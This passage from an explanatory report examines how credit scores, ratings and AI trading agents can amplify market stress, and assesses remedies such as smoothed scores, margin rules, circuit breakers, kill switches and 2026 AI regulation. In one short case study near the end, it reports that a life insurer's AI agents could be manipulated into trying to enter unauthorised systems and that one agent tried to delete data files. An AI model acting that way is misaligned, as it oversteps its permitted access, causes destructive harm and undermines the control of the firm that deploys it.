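A simulation can supply the comparison that real markets lack, because a researcher can run the same shock with and without a score. The BIS is preparing a simulated market of this kind with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare portfolio managers based on large language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. A BIS poster lists five aims, including finding out what makes the agents' decisions similar, whether they amplify stress, and how interventions change their behaviour. The BIS had published no results by June 2026.

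The fixed-rule managers serve as a comparison, because some herding would occur without any AI. If both kinds of manager sell after the same bad news, the news explains the selling better than the language models do. Researchers could also raise the share of AI managers step by step. Schmitt calls the result a crowding curve and recommends that developers publish one alongside a model's accuracy. Wang and Saxena produced a curve of this type when they counted crashes among 100 to 300 simulated agents.

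The Bank of England takes another approach by asking real firms how they would respond to a shock. In a system-wide exploratory scenario, it gives banks, funds and insurers the same hypothetical shock and works out the combined effect of their planned reactions. This can reveal incompatible plans. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them.

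Such an exercise can also give a rough estimate of loop gain. Suppose the scenario begins with a 5% fall in bond prices, and firms reply that they would sell £20 billion of bonds. If sales of that size would lower prices by a further 2%, the first-round gain is 0.4. The Bank can then ask the firms how they would respond to a fall of 7%. The estimate depends on the assumed effect of sales on prices and on how accurately staff predict what they would do in a panic.

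Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the Bank may base its next stress test on market turmoil caused by AI, though officials have decided nothing. The current exercise, on private markets, should finish in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, a different danger from AI agents selling together. In a test of AI turmoil, the Bank could ask firms that let agents trade to run the scenario through those agents, rather than rely on what staff expect. The firms could run it many times, because the same language model can respond differently to the same news.

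## How scores can be designed, published and regulated to weaken the feedback

Loop gain depends on how far a score moves when risk moves, how strongly users act on the score, and how much their actions change the risk. Halving any one of these responses halves the gain. For the invented bank in the first section, the gain would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and a shock would grow by a quarter instead of two thirds. A score's designer controls the first response. Contracts, margin rules and publication influence the second, and exchanges halt trading to reduce the third.

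### Slower scores

A point-in-time score describes a borrower's condition today. A through-the-cycle score, which rating agencies aim for, describes how the borrower would fare on average over good and bad years, so it changes less when the economy weakens or recovers.

The simplest way to slow a score is to average each new result with the old score, which stops overshooting. In the earlier lending example with a coefficient of −1.5, retraining alternated between 4% and 0% forever. If the lender moves only halfway towards each new default rate, it publishes 4%, 2%, 1.5% and 1.63%, and settles at the correct 1.6%. Averaging helps much less with a self-fulfilling score. With a coefficient of 0.5, the lender still ends up at 8%, only later, because borrowers react to the score as strongly as before. The delay helps mainly when the original shock passes before the score has fully responded to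 it.

Through-the-cycle scores are also less accurate. Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken estimated in 2006 that the method delays agencies' downgrades by about half a year and upgrades by about nine months, and makes ratings worse at predicting defaults. Enron kept investment-grade ratings until four days before it filed for bankruptcy. Lenders who distrust a slow rating can switch to a faster score, such as a default probability computed from share prices, in which case the smoothing does little to weaken the feedback.

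A regulator can instead keep the score up to date and smooth the rule that depends on it. International rules require banks to hold more capital when the default probabilities of their loans rise, so a recession can force them to lend less. In 2010 Rafael Repullo, Jesús Saurina and Carlos Trucharte compared the two approaches using Spanish company loans. They preferred to leave the probabilities alone and adjust the total capital requirement, adding about 6.5% for each standard deviation by which economic growth exceeded its average. This would let banks continue to set interest rates using up-to-date scores.

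The countercyclical capital buffer works similarly. Banks build it up in normal times, and the regulator releases it when losses threaten lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November reports that the Committee kept the UK buffer at 2% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count more. The Committee released the buffer after the Brexit referendum and again at the start of the pandemic.

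### Graded responses in place of triggers

A bank that dips into its other capital buffers faces automatic limits on dividends and other payouts. The Bank of England notes that, partly for this reason, banks hold extra capital to avoid using these buffers, sometimes worth several percentage points of risk-weighted assets. Its Committee wants a single buffer that banks could use without automatic limits on payouts. It would prefer to agree this with other countries and will review progress at the end of 2027.

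A graded response can also make a correct forecast possible. In the earlier example, no published forecast could be right because the supervisor stepped in once the score reached 5%, and its order cut the bank's risk from 8% to 2%. Suppose the supervisor instead demands more capital for each percentage point of the published score, p, and each point lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. The true risk is then 8% − 0.6p, so a published forecast of 5% is correct, since 8% − 0.6 × 5% = 5%.

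The bank in this example stays at a risk of 5%, though, when a firm order would have cut it to 2%. Supervisors with more discretion may also wait too long to act. The US Congress introduced automatic capital triggers in 1991 because supervisors had let insolvent savings banks stay open. But these triggers could also come late, because a bank's reported capital lags behind its actual condition. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that most banks whose falling capital set off the triggers later failed.

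A smooth rule, with no threshold, can still amplify a fall if the reaction is strong enough. For example, a leveraged exchange-traded fund promises a multiple of an index's daily return. With £100 million of investors' money and a multiple of two, it needs £200 million of exposure to the index. If the index falls by 10%, the fund loses £20 million, leaving £80 million of investors' money and £180 million of exposure. Its target is now £160 million of exposure, so it has to sell £20 million by the end of the day. The Bank of England cites recent swings in South Korean shares as evidence that such selling can deepen a fall.

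### Margin rules that limit sudden increases

Clearing houses can weaken the forced-selling loop by raising margins less abruptly. European rules have given them three ways to do so since 2013. They can collect 25% more margin than their model calculates and let traders draw on the surplus in a crisis. They can give past periods of stress a weight of at least 25% in the margin calculation. Or they can set a floor on margins based on ten years of volatility.

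With a 25% surplus to draw on when margin requirements rose in August 2024, a trader in Japan with no other spare cash would have had to sell 22% to 31% of the position instead of 38% to 44%. But traders would have had to post a quarter more collateral on every ordinary day. A clearing house could cap the increase without first collecting a surplus, but it might then hold too little collateral to cover a trader's default, and other members would bear the loss.

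These tools have softened margin increases without preventing them. Three global standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee, reported that clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020, years after the European rules took effect. David Murphy, Michalis Vasios and Nicholas Vause of the Bank of England compared several tools and found that the benefits depended heavily on how the tools were set.

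Borrowers can hold the surplus themselves. After the gilt crisis of 2022, the Bank of England recommended that the leveraged funds used by pension schemes be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Holding this surplus weakens the same loop but lowers the schemes' returns in calm years.

### Deliberate variety of models

Variety reduces herding because separate models' errors partly cancel. This can help even if some firms have to use worse models, which is the usual objection to variety. Suppose every trader uses one model with an error variance of 1. If they switch to many separate models, each with an error variance of v, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error approaches vρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the separate models could have twice the error variance of the shared one before the market as a whole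 made larger mistakes.

With a correlation of 0.96, which Zhang measured among three language models, the separate models could be only about 4% worse.

As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, individual firms have little reason to accept even this trade. A firm that gives up the best scoring model bears all the losses from its extra errors, while the benefit is spread over the market, so getting firms to use different models would probably take a rule or a subsidy.

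Bank capital regulation shows a risk of such a rule. Regulators let large banks estimate default risk with their own models, and the models did vary. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks using their own models systematically understated risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. This floor makes understatement harder, but it also makes banks' capital requirements more alike.

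Firms can use the same forecast but act on it differently. In the earlier example of a thousand lenders, different cut-offs turned a sudden loss of funding into a gradual one. Varying the cut-offs does not make the score less accurate, though some lenders would have to give up the cut-off that suits them best. The effect is also more predictable than that of mixing language models, which produced bubbles only some of the time in the experiments by Saxena and colleagues.

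### Who hears a warning, and when

A warning cannot start a run if it reaches only people who can fix the problem. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, have run a joint early-warning exercise since 2009. Twice a year, their staff privately describe unlikely but damaging risks to finance ministers and central bank governors and do not publish the warnings.

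Outsiders therefore cannot count how many of the warnings came true, or tell whether anyone acted on them. Publishing the warnings after a delay would let outsiders do both. American law already takes a similar approach to emergency loans. The Federal Reserve must name banks that borrow from its discount window, but only about two years later, so depositors learn of the loans too late to run, unlike those who read the lists of 1932.

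Secrecy does not stop people from guessing. Before the 2010 law that requires this delayed disclosure, the Federal Reserve did not name the borrowers at all. Olivier Armantier and co-authors found that in 2007 and 2008 banks still paid about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere, because they feared others would find out if they borrowed from the Fed.

A partly secret list can also give false comfort. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, publishes the number and combined assets of its problem banks but not their names. In early 2008 those assets totalled $26 billion, so IndyMac, a Californian bank with about $32 billion, could not have been on the list. In late June a senator released a letter questioning IndyMac's strength, depositors withdrew $1.3 billion in 11 days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. IndyMac was already in serious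 trouble, so the letter mainly affected the timing of its closure, but depositors might have reacted more calmly to regular information than to a sudden revelation.

The European Union regulates when agencies can publish sovereign ratings. In November 2011 Standard & Poor's mistakenly told some subscribers during trading hours that it had downgraded France, and French bond yields rose before it issued a correction. Under a law passed in 2013, agencies must announce their rating dates for the coming year and publish on a Friday, after markets close and at least an hour before they reopen. They can schedule at most three dates a year for ratings that the government did not request. An agency may depart from its calendar if it explains why, as Standard & Poor's did when it downgraded the United Kingdom three days after the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum.

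The calendar gives investors a weekend to read the report and governments time to reply, so it mainly reduces hasty selling. Investors remain just as likely to act together, because they all see the same rating at the same time. Speculators can also trade ahead of a known date. Calmer bond markets after 2013 are weak evidence that the rule works, since the European Central Bank had promised in 2012 to support the euro.

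### Less reliance on ratings

A downgrade does less damage if fewer rules force investors to respond to it. In principles published in October 2010, the Financial Stability Board asked regulators to remove ratings from laws and standards where possible, and asked banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. It wanted to reduce "cliff effects", in which one downgrade makes many investors sell at once. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of July 2010, required federal agencies to review their regulations within a year and to replace references to ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators, for instance, now classify a security as investment grade if its issuer has adequate capacity to repay.

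The clearest evidence of such a change's effects comes from insurers, which American states regulate and section 939A does not cover. From 2009 the states replaced ratings with loss estimates from two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, when setting capital requirements for mortgage securities. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, which is what a weaker forced-selling loop should produce. But the change also reduced the capital that insurers had to hold against these securities. An earlier paper by Becker and Opp put the 2012 requirement at $3.7 billion, compared with $19.4 billion under the old system. Insurers then bought more risky new issues. Replacing three agencies with two modelling firms also did not make opinions in the market more varied.

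Private contracts have changed less. Section 939A applies to federal regulations and would not have affected collateral clauses like AIG's. Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner studied the investment rules of bond funds and pension funds and found no decline in the use of ratings after the reforms. This is understandable because a pension fund needs a simple way to stop its managers from taking too much risk, and doing its own analysis would cost more than using a published rating.

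The Federal Reserve also used ratings in its emergency purchases of company bonds in April 2020. It bought bonds of companies that had been investment grade on 22 March, even if agencies had since downgraded them slightly. Using the earlier rating kept the test of quality simple and prevented most new downgrades from making companies ineligible.

Dodd-Frank also increased the agencies' legal liability for bad ratings. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that the agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings. A law meant to make ratings more careful could therefore raise borrowing costs for a company near a credit cliff.

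### Circuit breakers and the pull of the threshold

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. The halt gives slower buyers time to arrive and traders time to find cash for margin calls. But traders who see prices approaching the threshold may sell sooner.

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, based on the CSI 300 share index, and suspended it within a week.

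| | China, January 2016 | United States, since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 15 minutes after a 5% move | 15 minutes after a 7% fall |
| Second level | 7%, which ended trading for the day | 13%, which brings another 15 minutes |
| Third level | None | 20%, which ends trading for the day |
| What happened | The index reached both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January | The S&P 500 reached the first level on four days in March 2020 and never the second |

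On 4 January the Chinese index's loss grew from 5% to 7% in the seven minutes after the first halt. On 7 January the whole session, including the halt, lasted about half an hour.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy shares. While the market is open, optimists can sell gradually as prices fall and so never lose everything. A halt until the end of the day prevents this, so they have to repay their loans before it begins. The pessimists must then hold more shares, and the price at the halt depends on what they will pay, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth.

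Traders foresee this lower price and sell before the halt. The prospect of a halt therefore makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold, and this effect strengthens as the price gets closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. A longer halt should make it stronger, because traders who borrow face more risk while they cannot sell.

The Chinese episode fits the model but does not prove it, because other factors may also have pushed prices down. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. On 11 January, after the authorities had suspended the breaker, the index again fell by about 5% but did not reach 7%. This is consistent with a magnet effect, but it is only one day of evidence.

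Evidence from the United States is mixed. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. About 25 minutes after trading resumed, the index reached the next limit, which closed the market. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders hurried to trade before the closure. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect in March 2020 and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But its members had helped design the rules, and on 16 March the S&P 500 fell by about 12%, only a percentage point short of the second level. The American levels are far apart and the halt at the second is short, which may explain part of the difference from China.

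### Would a kill switch for AI trading work?

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said simulations could explore whether markets need similar controls for AI, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as a research question and did not set out a design. The simulations could also examine whether to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

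The case for a kill switch is strong when a single program is faulty. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A switch that stopped the program after one minute would have prevented most of the loss. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

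A market-wide kill switch is harder to justify, because there may be no faulty model. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, each agent followed a language model's ordinary response to bad news. In such a crash, an authority would have to act on the fall in prices, so the switch would be a circuit breaker with the same magnet effect.

In the earlier example, selling £100 million of shares over four minutes lowered their price by 7%. A ten-minute pause early in the sale, while slower investors kept lining up purchases, would reduce the fall to 2%. But if the sellers expected the pause and finished within two minutes, before it began, the price would fall by 8%. AI agents could be especially good at anticipating a published threshold, since they can read the rule and act within seconds.

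Stopping only the AI agents would create another problem, because some of them would be buying. In May 2010 some shares fell to a cent after market makers had switched off their own systems. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders could not reliably compare a fund's price with the value of the shares it held, and some funds traded far below that value. Regulators would also have to know which orders came from AI. The disclosures that Meng and Chen studied were too vague even to show when an adviser had started using it.

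These cases suggest that a short pause is better than a shutdown, and that the threshold should be well outside ordinary price movements. Researchers could use the simulated market of Project Logos to test whether knowing about the switch changes how early agents sell, by telling only half of them about it.

### The rules in December 2026

Most current AI rules for finance address one firm at a time. On 15 October 2026, the FSB published its final list of 12 voluntary practices for adopting AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that four concern a firm's overall governance and eight concern particular systems, for instance their data, testing and human oversight. In one case study of the kind of problem they address, a life insurer testing AI agents found that people could manipulate the agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent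 tried to delete data files.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), assumed that responsible adoption by firms would reduce risks to the whole system. That is true of data breaches and faulty models, but firms that each follow all 12 practices can still herd. The draft also suggested lighter measures for smaller firms, even though a thousand small firms that use the same model can move a market like one very large firm. The twelfth practice, under which firms would consider whether their suppliers are too concentrated, comes closest to addressing the collective problem. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the Board did not develop the draft practices to address risks from frontier AI models, though some would help.

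In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators narrowed their guidance on how banks manage the risk of errors in their models. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, explained that the new text covers traditional models and basic AI but not generative or agentic AI. She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that newer technology may need a different approach. She expects banks to rely on other risk-management practices in the meantime. The head of one of the other agencies confirmed the exclusion in May, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). The guidance therefore covers a bank's ordinary credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that reads the model's score and moves money.

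The EU's AI Act treats systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. Lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. That could help with the lender that never learns how rejected applicants would have repaid, but the duty may not apply if the lender retrains its model separately and releases a new version each year. The Act's credit-scoring category also excludes company ratings and trading systems.

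European borrowers already have some protection. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data-protection law if lenders rely heavily on it.

The table separates these rules from those that affect many firms at once.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's 12 practices | Voluntary | One firm's use of AI |
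| US model-risk guidance | Excludes generative and agentic AI | One bank's traditional models |
| EU AI Act on credit scoring | Duties start in December 2027 | One provider's or lender's system |
| UK critical third parties regime | Authorities are still putting it into practice | Many firms depending on one supplier |
| European margin rules | In force | Many traders having to sell together |
| EU calendar for sovereign ratings | In force | Many investors reacting to one rating |
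| US market-wide circuit breakers | In force | Many traders selling at once |

The last three were written before the current generation of AI, and they apply whether a person, a simple formula or an AI agent makes the decision.

The UK's critical third parties regime lets regulators oversee companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. The government had not named any company by April 2026. Reuters reported that month that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026, and that the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee had complained of powers "sitting unused". From 18 March 2027 firms will have to report their important suppliers in a common format, which should show regulators when many firms depend on the same supplier. The Bank of England said in November that the regime would only partly address some risks from frontier AI. The regime is better suited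 to cloud failures than to herding, because a supplier's model can lead thousands of clients to sell the same asset even when it runs without interruption.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has approached the collective problem mostly through monitoring and research. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In November, according to Business Quarter, it called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It has not said what level of autonomy, or how many firms using the same model, would require a new rule.
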